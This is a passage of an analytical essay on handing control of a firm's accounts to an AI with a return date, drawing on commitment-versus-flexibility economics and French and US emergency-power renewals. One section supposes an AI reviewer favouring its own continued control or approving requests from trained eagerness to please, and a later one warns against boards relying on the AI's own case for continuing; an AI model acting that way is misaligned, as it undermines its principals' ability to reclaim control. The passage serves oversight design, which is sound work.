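The main drawback of a notice period is that it delays informed Anna, whose bookkeeper resigns on 28 February. She asks for more time that day, but the change takes effect only on 7 March, so she has to run the accounts without help for six days. Laibson acknowledges the same drawback in his model, which leaves out unforeseen emergencies and therefore the value of getting at one's money quickly.

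A longer notice period is more likely to outlast her reluctance, but bad news is also more likely to come too late for her to change the date in time. Suppose each week has a 5 per cent chance of bringing news that would justify a delay, and that coping without the AI would then take her an extra 20 hours a week. With a week's notice, news that comes too late leaves her without the AI for half a week on average, so her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 hours, or half an hour. With two weeks' notice, such news is twice as likely and leaves her without the AI for twice as long, so the expected loss is four times as high, or two hours.

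Suppose also that if she becomes reluctant before the notice deadline, she postpones for a total of five weeks and loses 10 hours. The chances in the second column are guesses, since no study provides them.

| Notice period | Chance that reluctance starts before the deadline | Expected hours lost to procrastination | Expected hours lost to late news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
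| 1 week | 20% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 weeks | 10% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 weeks | 5% | 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

A week is best on these figures, but only by a small margin. If Anna would otherwise procrastinate for six months and lose 52 hours, the totals for one, two and four weeks become 10.9, 7.2 and 10.6, so she should choose two weeks. Two weeks is also best if late news makes her lose only 5 hours a week instead of 20, for example because the rule makes an exception for emergencies.

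## Exceptions decided by reasons, price or a second person

A week's notice doesn't help informed Anna if her bookkeeper resigns on 28 February. She could add an exception for late news, but she would then need a way to tell good late requests from bad ones. The test could be her reasons, a payment from her, or somebody else's judgment. Economists have studied when such exceptions are worth having, starting with a rule that has none.

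### A limit with freedom inside it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how much freedom a person should leave her later self. She has an amount y to divide between spending now, c, and spending later, k. Just before she spends, she learns how urgent her present needs are, which the model calls θ. A broken boiler would raise it. The two selves want to maximise different things:

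Earlier self: E[θU(c) + W(k)]

Later self: θU(c) + βW(k)

Both selves must keep c + k within y. U and W turn spending into wellbeing, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The selves agree about how much an urgent need matters and disagree only about β. But only the later self observes θ, and nobody else can check it, so the earlier self can only remove some options in advance.

She should remove none of them if β is 1, and all but one if she knows θ in advance. The problem becomes interesting when she faces both temptation and news.

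Dividing the later self's formula by β gives (θ/β)U(c) + W(k), so she chooses exactly as the earlier self would if the need were θ/β instead of θ. With a β of 0.8, she treats every need as a quarter more urgent than it is. When the need is close to the most urgent one possible, she wants to spend more than the earlier self would accept for any reason at all. The earlier self gains nothing by letting her choose in that range, so she should set a limit. The best limit starts to bind at the urgency θₚ that satisfies

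θₚ/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ]

The earlier self should set the limit at the amount she would choose for the average of the cases that will reach it. The later self can choose any amount below the limit.

Amador and colleagues prove that no other way of removing options beats this simple limit, provided that (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) rises with θ up to θₚ. Here f is the probability density of θ, and F(θ) is the chance of a need no more urgent than θ. Roughly, this means that needs must not become rare too abruptly as they become more urgent. If they do, forbidding a range in the middle can help, so that the later self has to choose between a little and a lot. The condition holds for many common distributions, and for nearly all of them when the bias is slight.

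Some of their other results were wrong. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of them and showed that the best contract sometimes makes people throw money away, including when their need is greatest. The theorem about simple limits is not one of the two.

The model also assumes that the earlier self is right about β. Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a parent who wants a child to study more than the child wants to, and it holds whether or not the parent ought to have a say. In Anna's case, the model shows how her January self can best get her way, but it doesn't settle whether she should.

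### Limiting the total delay

Suppose that by 1 March Anna has learned something that justifies a delay of s weeks by her January standards, and that s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6. If she delays by d weeks, she gains s × d now and loses d²/2 later. January Anna would choose d = s. March Anna counts the later loss at only 80% of its size, so she chooses d = 1.25 × s. For example, she takes five weeks when four are justified.

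With these assumptions, the best limit on the total delay is 6/(2 − β) weeks, which is 5 weeks at a β of 0.8. The limit binds whenever at least 4 weeks are justified, and the average justified delay in those cases is 5 weeks, as the formula requires. The limit falls to about 4.1 weeks with the gym members' β of 0.55 and rises to 5.6 with a β of 0.93, so Anna can choose a reasonable limit without knowing her β very precisely.

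The 5-week limit removes more than half of the loss her bias would cause if she chose freely. Forbidding all postponement would be far worse, with a loss 16 times as large as under free choice. But that comparison overstates the case for free choice, because the model assumes that everyone has some reason for the delay they want and only exaggerates it. When Anna is tired, she asks for a delay without any reason. If she is naive, she will use all five weeks, one at a time, and add 10 hours to the year-end, which is still far less than the 52 hours she would add by delaying until the end of August.

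The limit should be on the total weeks of extension rather than the number of requests. Three extensions of any length could last for months, while three one-day extensions might run out before a replacement bookkeeper has settled in. Even a well-chosen limit can fail, because Anna sets it when she knows least and can't get more time if something serious happens after she has used it up.

### Checking only the big requests

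In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) added the option of paying for a check that reveals how strong the person's reason is. If checks are cheap enough, the best rule in their model is what they call a threshold with an escape clause. The person chooses freely up to a limit. If she needs a good deal more, she can ask for a check, and she then gets the amount the facts justify, which may be less than she asked for. If the check shows she should never have asked, she pays a penalty.

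Checking everyone is never best, however little the checks cost, because letting people take a small amount unchecked avoids needless checks on those who would have asked for little anyway.

An escape clause also changes the best limit on unchecked delay. Suppose a check is worthwhile for Anna only when more than 3.6 weeks of delay are justified. The limit then falls from 5 weeks to 3, because it no longer has to allow for her most serious reasons. If 3.3 weeks are justified, she gets 3 and goes without the other two days.

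When checks have intermediate costs, the best rule may be to check medium-sized requests and let the largest ones through unchecked. This works only if whoever runs the rule is willing to grant some people more than they need, even after a check has shown how much they need. Halac and Yared show that if nobody can commit to doing that, the ordinary escape clause is best whenever checks are worth having. If the evidence supports three weeks, Anna's accountant is unlikely to approve five, so Anna can ignore the rule that leaves the largest requests unchecked.

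Escape clauses of this kind are common. Some firms let sales staff give small discounts but make them ask a supervisor about large ones. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe similar world trade rules, under which governments can set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but must verify their circumstances to exceed it.

Halac and Yared assume that a check always reveals the truth. They expect their results to hold if the check is slightly inaccurate, but a very inaccurate check would be just another cost.

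### Charging for more time

With a fee, nobody has to check Anna's reason, because she decides for herself whether it is worth paying for. On 1 March, a week's delay feels to her like a gain of only 24 minutes, so a fee worth 24 minutes of her time is enough to stop her. If her β were 0.55, the delay would feel like a gain of 3.4 hours, and the fee would have to be worth that much of her time.

If waiting a week for a new bookkeeper would cut the work from 16 hours to 12, as in the earlier example, she would accept the 3.4-hour fee and wait. That is the right decision, but the fee takes most of the 4 hours that waiting actually saves her. *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012) points to evidence that a sudden need for cash is a major cause of early withdrawals from savings accounts, so fees of this kind often fall on people with good reasons. It still argues that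 a penalty can be part of the best contract, even though the money is lost.

The right size of fee is known only if everyone has the same bias. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Illiquidity*, calculated how a government should restrict retirement savings when people are naive about their present bias. If everyone has the same present bias, measured by β, a single account with an early-withdrawal penalty of about 1 − β is close to optimal (20 per cent if β is 0.8). If β varies between people, one account with unrestricted withdrawals and one with no early withdrawals do nearly as well together as any scheme, however complicated. Adding an account with a moderate penalty helps little, and the most biased people pay most of the penalties.

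In their calculation the government shares the penalties among everyone, but Anna has nobody to share hers with. She also doesn't know her β. If she sets the fee too low, she will pay it and delay anyway, which is the danger John describes for overconfident people who choose their own penalties. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) finds that the best incentives for governments that only penalties can restrain are all-or-nothing. A fee that starts at £5 and rises with each request would be a poor design by that standard.

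If Anna does want a fee, she should have to pay it on the day, because she would discount a charge added to the year-end bill by β, as she does everything that comes later. The fee should go to a charity or to her staff, because if it went to the AI's supplier, the supplier would earn more each time she was late.

People who want a restraint often prefer a strict one. *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which Americans divided money between an ordinary account and one that restricted withdrawals until a date they chose. When both accounts paid the same interest, people put 39 per cent of the money into the restricted account if it charged 10 per cent for early withdrawals, 45 per cent if it charged 20 per cent and 56 per cent if it banned them. When the restricted account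 paid slightly more interest, about 60 per cent went into it whatever the penalty, probably because it also attracted people who didn't want a restraint.

### Accepted reasons and proof

Anna could instead write down in January which reasons will count, such as illness or the loss of her bookkeeper. American retirement plans usually let savers take money out early for reasons set in advance, such as avoiding eviction or paying for medical bills or a funeral. *How America withstands financial hardships* (Clark, 2026) reports how often participants did so in 2025 in plans run by the investment company Vanguard.

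| What the saver must provide | Share of plans | Participants who withdrew money |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that prove the hardship | 10% | 2.5% |
| A short summary, with documents kept in case anyone asks | 87% | 6.4% |
| Only their own word | 3% | 8.5% |

Employers chose these procedures, so their staff may have differed in other ways. We also can't tell from the figures whether paperwork mainly stops people who have no real hardship or people too overwhelmed by hardship to fill in a form. But a threefold difference suggests that the standard of proof matters at least as much as the list.

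The savings experiments had a similar result. One version of the restricted account allowed early withdrawals only in a financial emergency, but savers alone judged whether they had one. To withdraw, they were supposed to type "I attest that I have a financial emergency", although the website accepted any text. This account attracted 45 per cent of the money, compared with 54 per cent for an account in the same experiment that banned early withdrawals completely. It also did little to prevent early withdrawals, and Beshears and colleagues suspect that lying was too easy.

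Asking for proof brings in facts that somebody else can check. Amador and colleagues point out that if outsiders could verify every reason, people could write the reasons into the contract and wouldn't have to trade commitment against flexibility. A resignation letter dated 28 February comes close to a verifiable reason. It proves that the bookkeeper left, but not that Anna needs a week or that she couldn't do the handover without help. To rule out invented letters, the proof should come directly from the bookkeeper, a doctor or the bank rather than through Anna.

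Both rules fail when a good reason is missing from the list or leaves no documents. Converted Anna, for example, has no document to prove her change of mind. People can also start using the listed exceptions habitually. According to Clark, 46 per cent of the people who made a hardship withdrawal in 2025 made more than one, and 21 per cent made at least three. A newer American rule for emergencies limits repeat use. It allows savers to withdraw up to $1,000 a year on their word alone, but bars a second withdrawal for up to three years unless they have repaid the first. Anna could likewise refuse herself a second extension on the same grounds until she has taken the accounts back.

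### Asking someone else

Anna might name a friend or her business partner in January and let the date move only if that person agrees. Some savings schemes do this physically, with a locked box whose key somebody else holds. A person who knows Anna well can recognise reasons that no list contains. A friend could tell whether she has really changed her mind or is only tired, for example by remembering that she said much the same about her tax return when she was tired.

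Friends also find it hard to say no, because refusing Anna means an awkward evening and agreeing has no downside for them. A business partner might refuse just to win an argument about the launch, or agree too readily to avoid helping with the books. Anna should pick someone who neither gains from a delay nor has to do the work, and should also name a deputy. If neither replies, the date should stand, because otherwise Anna would get an extension just because they were away.

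An independent reviewer, such as an accountant who charges by the hour, finds it easier to refuse but knows less about Anna and takes longer. As with the slow Dutch approvals of psychiatric treatment, the wait must not become a postponement, so if the accountant hasn't decided by 1 March, Anna gets the accounts back while the review continues.

### One hundred requests

To compare these rules, suppose an AI receives 100 postponement requests. Twenty are based on real news, and granting one of them gains the principal 10. The other 80 come from present bias, and granting one of those loses her 4. A reviewer judges three-quarters of each kind correctly, and each review loses the principal 0.5. A notice period blocks all the biased requests, but also half of the sound ones because their news came too late.

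| Rule | Sound requests granted | Biased requests granted | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 20 | 80 | 0 | −120 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer | 15 | 20 | 50 | +20 |
| Notice period | 10 | 0 | 0 | +100 |

The reviewer grants twice as many bad requests as the notice period grants good ones, because there are so many bad requests. The reviewer must be right at least 72 per cent of the time to be worth having, and more than 90 per cent of the time to beat the notice period.

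The best rule depends on what share of requests are sound. If that share is q, obeying gains an average of 10q − 4(1 − q) per request. This is above zero, and so better than always refusing, when q is more than 4/14, or about 29 per cent. Above about 45 per cent, obeying also beats the reviewer and the notice period. No study gives the true share, and it probably varies between requests. Anna's first request may well have a more than 29 per cent chance of being sound, and her tenth less than that.

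The notice period may also work less well in practice than it does here. If 20 of the 80 biased requests got through, perhaps because people had learned to ask early, its total would fall to +20, the same as the reviewer's.

Combining rules can work better than using either alone. If the reviewer considered all 90 requests that the notice period had blocked, the result would be a loss of 50, because 80 of them are biased. Suppose instead that the reviewer sees only requests with third-party proof, which 8 of the 10 sound requests and 10 of the 80 biased ones have. The reviewer then adds 41, for a total of +141, because the proof requirement removes 70 biased requests before the reviewer has to judge them.

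### Whether the AI may judge the reasons

Anna's AI could review her requests for almost nothing. If it were as accurate as the human reviewer, it would score +70 instead of +20. It also has the payroll, bank records and all her earlier messages, so it may have more information about the firm than the accountant does.

But the AI would be ruling on whether it keeps control of Anna's money. In Halac and Yared's model, the person who wanted the limit pays for the check and gains nothing from a needless exception. The AI may favor granting exceptions, because its supplier charges by the month or because its training rewarded it for saying yes to users. If, without lying, it gave Anna the benefit of the doubt and approved 38 of the 80 biased requests instead of 20, its reviews would lose all their value.

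Anna could let the AI refuse requests but never approve them, so that its judgement could only end its own control. That would remove the conflict of interest, but it would let the AI drop the accounts whenever they became difficult, and the AI would also have to practise disbelieving its principal. A second AI from another supplier would have no stake in the answer and might be good enough when little is at risk.

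Some parts of the job need no judgement. The AI can count the weeks already used, check whether a request came in time, and confirm that the accountant has approved it. It can also send the accountant documents, as long as it sends the complete record of Anna's requests.

### A handback clause for Anna

Anna could combine these pieces in January, using the three-week limit from the example with an escape clause. She would leave out the fee because she doesn't know her β.

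1. **Return.** The AI returns control of the accounts to Anna at 9 am on 1 March. She chose this date because she wants to know where the firm's money goes. After that, the AI makes only the payments she has approved.
2. **Earlier return.** If Anna asks for the accounts sooner, the AI returns them at once.
3. **Postponement with notice.** Anna may postpone the return for any reason if she asks at least seven days before it is due. These postponements may not add up to more than three weeks.
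4. **Postponement without notice, or beyond three weeks.** Anna's accountant must agree in writing. The accountant needs proof, from someone other than Anna, of an event that she did not know about when she last set the date. Examples are the loss of her bookkeeper, a serious illness or a failure at the bank. The product launch does not count. The accountant decides the length, up to two weeks for each event.
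5. **No answer.** If neither the accountant nor the named deputy has agreed by the time the return is due, the AI returns the accounts.
6. **The AI's part.** The AI sends the accountant the full record of Anna's requests. It does not recommend an answer or judge her reasons.
7. **Handing over again.** After the return, the AI may take the accounts again seven days after Anna asks. She must first have run at least one payroll herself.
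8. **Changes to this clause.** A change that makes the return earlier or postponement harder applies at once. Any other change applies after seven days.
9. **The bank.** The AI's access to the accounts expires when the return is due. The bank renews it only under points 3, 4 and 7.

If tired Anna writes on 1 March, the accounts come back to her, because she has given no notice and has no proof. Informed Anna can have her bookkeeper confirm the resignation to the accountant on 28 February, and will probably get the week. Converted Anna can postpone until 22 March if she gives notice. She must then run the accounts herself for a week before the AI can take them for a new term, which will annoy her if she has really changed her mind.

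The clause still lets Anna ask for an extra week as a precaution, but she can lose at most three weeks that way, or 6 hours of extra work. The clause depends most on the accountant, who may be busy at the end of February. Before she signs, Anna should ask whether the accountant can answer within a day and what that would cost.

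## How expiry dates on government powers have held

If Anna chooses 1 March and it turns out to be a bad date, she has to do the ledgers herself. When the principal is an organisation, the people who set a date may have left before it arrives. Suppose Anna's firm has grown and five directors now run it. In January they let the AI handle the finances until 1 March. Two of them retire in February, and the new board wants more time before taking the finances back.

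The new directors could want this even if they aren't tired. If the finance director is leaving on 8 March, a week's delay saves her ten hours of work, but her successor spends twelve. Phelps and Pollak's β originally measured how much one generation cares about the next, and on a board it could similarly measure how much directors care about their successors.

### Binding other people

Spinoza thought that kings follow Ulysses's example when they tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. Such a king binds himself, but it is less clear that a country binds itself when it adopts a constitution.

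In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster suggested that voters use regular elections to protect themselves against their own impulses. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he called this a mistake and wrote that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". He thought that constitutions may bind people other than those who wrote them, or may bind nobody, because a country can amend or ignore its constitution with no outside party to stop it. He also thought that a person has a planning part that can restrain the impulsive part, but that no group in society has an inherent claim to restrain the others.

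Rothwell's dissertation *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) argues that Elster gave up on constitutional precommitment too soon. In her view, people have many commitments they never chose, so a constitution can commit citizens who had no say in it. She also argues that a commitment doesn't have to make breaking it physically impossible. In an example she takes from Elster, a man who tells his friends he is giving up smoking can still smoke, but they will make sarcastic comments if he does. Similarly, a government that ignores its constitution can still give orders, but they won't count as valid law.

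This helps explain how 1 March can be the firm's date even if none of the current directors chose it. It doesn't explain why they should be unable to change it, since the January board was not wiser than the March board.

When two laws conflict, the later one repeals the earlier one. One justification is that the current legislature represents the current public. Another is that it presumably knew about the earlier law and meant to replace it. Neither fully explains why a legislature can't declare in advance that its own law will prevail, since the earlier legislature also knew that a later one might disagree. But if legislatures could do this, each generation would try to bind later ones while escaping the limits set by earlier ones.

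An expiry date is compatible with the rule, because the next legislature can still renew the power. The date only changes what happens if the legislature does nothing. How much that matters depends on who must agree to a renewal.

### Six extensions in France

France declared a state of emergency on 14 November 2015, the day after terrorist attacks that killed 130 people. Officials could then search homes and put people under house arrest without asking a judge first. Only Parliament could extend the emergency beyond twelve days. The deputy Didier Paris's 2017 report to the National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, gives the dates of the extensions and the main reasons for them.

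| Parliament voted in | New end date | Event or reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | February 2016 | The attacks of 13 November |
| February 2016 | May 2016 | No particular event |
| May 2016 | July 2016 | The Euro 2016 football championship and the Tour de France |
| July 2016 | January 2017 | The attack in Nice a week earlier |
| December 2016 | July 2017 | The 2017 elections |
| July 2017 | November 2017 | A continuing threat, and time to pass a new law |

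Under Anna's clause, the product launch isn't a valid reason for delay, because she knew about it when she set the date. Only the votes of November 2015 and July 2016 clearly pass that test. The Nice attack came twelve days before the emergency was due to end, much as the bookkeeper in the informed Anna's case resigned the day before the handback. The football championship and the elections had been scheduled long in advance.

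The test may be too strict here, because a foreseeable election can still attract terrorists. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that the interior minister defended the fifth extension on these grounds and called the threat "extremely high". The organisation replied that terrorism would remain a threat for the foreseeable future. This objection is reasonable, because a reason that will still be true at every later deadline can justify renewing a power for ever.

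How often officials used the powers is better evidence of whether they needed them. They had ordered about 4,500 searches by the end of June 2017, nearly half of them in the first twelve days. In the first half of 2017 they carried out 161, less than one a day. The French government argued that the later searches were rarer because officials were choosing their targets more carefully. That may be true, but such low use suggests that the later extensions mostly kept a power in reserve.

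The French parliament did little to test the government's case for extending the state of emergency. *The State of Emergency in France* (Hennette-Vauchez, 2018) found that parliament never shortened an extension and once granted six months when the government had asked for three. Members relied on the opinion of the Council of State, which is both the government's adviser and the highest administrative court, and the Council relied on information from the government. The fifth extension passed the National Assembly by 299 votes to 32, according to *France Votes Yet Again to Extend the State of Emergency* (Asgeirsson, 2016).

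The emergency finally lapsed on 1 November 2017, as planned, but a new terrorism law replaced it (Daily Sabah, *Two-year-long state of emergency ends in France, replaced with new terrorism law*, 2017). That law, enacted two days earlier, made the main powers permanent. Paris's report had promised stronger safeguards and a narrower purpose, so the law was not simply a continuation of the emergency. Still, the directors of Anna's firm could do something similar by signing a permanent contract with the AI on 27 February and then letting the temporary one expire on time.

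In December 2015, France's Constitutional Council held that house arrest orders could not continue into an extension of the state of emergency unless officials renewed each one, which forced them to look again at individual cases. The number of people under house arrest fell sharply after the first extension, though the initial panic was also passing. A board could copy this rule by making the AI's permissions to move cash, pay suppliers and chase invoices expire separately, so that renewing one does not renew the others.

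### Emergencies that one signature can renew

The United States also tried to put dates on emergency powers. According to Goitein's (2024) Senate testimony, *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Senator Charles Mathias discovered in the 1970s that an emergency declared in 1950 for the Korean War was still in force and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The Act also let Congress end an emergency at any time without the president's signature and required it to meet every six months to consider doing so.

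Goitein compares emergency powers to an advance medical directive because they are Congress's best guess about what a president might need in a crisis that moves too fast for legislation. But unlike a patient, who writes a directive for herself, Congress writes these powers for the president, who also decides each year whether to keep them.

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not bypass the president's signature in this way. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). So 34 of the 100 senators can keep it in force, even if everyone else in Congress wants it to end.

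The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies up to June 2026. The president had renewed 44 of them within the previous year, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. The oldest, which concerns Iran, dates from November 1979. Congress ended only one of the 91, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023.

Many of the 44 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or armed groups, and some of those sanctions may still be sensible after decades. We can't tell from the count how many renewals were routine. Stated reasons for each renewal would help, but the president does not always give new ones. Diamond reports that the January 2026 renewal of the national energy emergency came without any additional explanation.

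Presidents also renew emergencies that will run into their successors' terms. Donald Trump extended the southern border emergency on 15 January 2021, five days before leaving office. Joe Biden ended it on his first day, and Trump reinstated it on the day he returned in 2025. Biden had also renewed an emergency about the West Bank six days before Trump took over and ended it.

### Powers that did lapse

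Five of the 91 emergencies seem to have ended because nobody renewed them. The clearest case is the October 2009 swine flu emergency, which concerned a single outbreak. Two others, on power grid equipment and critical minerals, began under Trump in 2020 and came up for renewal under Biden. A fourth, on Russian uranium, expired in 2013, but a new emergency had protected the same property since 2012. The fifth was a 1980 emergency about Iran whose restrictions the president had lifted within a year. In these cases, the need had passed, a new president had taken office, or the government no longer depended on that declaration.

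A 1995 emergency declaration about Iranian oil technically lapsed by accident for two months in 2018, because the previous renewal had come early and the next one came late. Presidents kept renewing it afterwards. If an AI's bank access depended on a similar renewal, the access would stop on the day it expired, and somebody would notice.

Surveillance law offers a better example of an expiry date that held. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress expanded the FBI's power to demand business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, and set the expansion to expire at the end of 2005. Congress then extended it nine times, once after a brief gap. Two of the extensions lasted only five weeks each. But on 15 March 2020 the expanded power lapsed, because the House and the Senate had not agreed on terms for another extension.

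Section 215 ended because Congress disagreed and the president could not renew it alone, whereas an emergency under the National Emergencies Act continues when Congress disagrees. The nine extensions show that requiring a vote to renew a power doesn't guarantee that it will end, but the requirement did make an ending possible without a two-thirds majority.

### Who speaks for the board

An AI that works for a board also has to know what counts as the board's decision. Suppose the five directors reply by message on 1 March. Four tell the AI to return the accounts, and the fifth, who writes last, tells it to carry on. If the AI treats the board as one person and follows the latest message, it carries on. It would have returned the accounts if the fifth director had written first.

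The AI should treat the five messages as parts of one decision and count them, so that the order of votes doesn't decide the result. It makes sense for a later decision to replace an earlier one only after the AI has done this. If Anna alone said "return them" four times and then "carry on", the AI would normally follow her last message, because she has changed her mind and nobody has outvoted her.

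The board should therefore specify in January what counts as a decision, for instance a recorded vote that the company secretary sends to the AI. Otherwise the power to postpone will probably fall to whichever manager talks to the AI most, who may also have the most work to avoid by postponing.

Rules can make a power easier to end than to extend. Under a draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), an emergency ends on the earliest of several dates, including one that Congress sets by law and one that the president sets by proclamation. A firm could likewise let any two directors end an AI's control of its accounts early but require a full board vote to extend it. Two quarrelsome directors might end that control at a bad time, but the board could vote to restore it.

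### A fresh vote or a larger majority

POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, wants emergencies to expire after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend them, with another vote for every yearly renewal. Goitein recommends much the same. This would stop 34 senators from keeping an emergency in force, but it might not end many emergencies. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations if a bill to strengthen Congress's control became law, though they might be fewer or shorter. The French experience also suggests that legislators would approve most emergencies, since all six votes there led to extensions.

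A board might therefore require more than a simple majority. Suppose each of the five directors, judging independently, votes for an extension 80 per cent of the time when it is justified and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't.

| Votes needed | Justified extensions granted | Unjustified extensions granted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 32% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 9% |

The larger majority blocks most of the bad extensions but also blocks about a fifth of the good ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if bad requests are common. But the calculation fails if all the directors rely on the same briefing, because they will then tend to be right or wrong together. Even a three-quarters rule would not have stopped the French extension that passed by 299 votes to 32.

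Who briefs the directors may matter more than the size of the majority. If they rely on the AI's own account of whether it should continue, the AI will be in the same position as the French government, which supplied the information that supported each of its requests for more time. The directors should hear from someone outside the arrangement, such as the firm's auditor, before they vote.

### If nobody decides

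If the vote is tied or the board doesn't meet, the date should stand. The director who gave the January instruction may have retired by then, so the instruction should tell the AI to return the accounts to an office, such as the treasurer's, and name a deputy in case it is vacant. Unlike Anna, an organisation can completely lose the knowledge of how to do the work when one employee leaves, so the board should have the next treasurer run a payroll in February.

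When section 215 lapsed, the FBI could still use it in investigations that had already begun, much as Anna's AI could complete payments she had approved before control was returned.

A board can also make the AI's authority depend on who is in office. French law makes a state of emergency lapse if the government resigns, which lets new ministers decide whether to renew it. A firm could similarly end the AI's control 30 days after most of the board changes, unless the new directors vote to keep it. This would stop an outgoing board from committing its successors for a year, as departing presidents have tried to do. The French Parliament got around its country's rule with the fifth extension, which was partly meant to keep the emergency from lapsing when the government resigned after the elections. To prevent this, the firm should let only the incoming directors waive its rule, after they have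 taken office.
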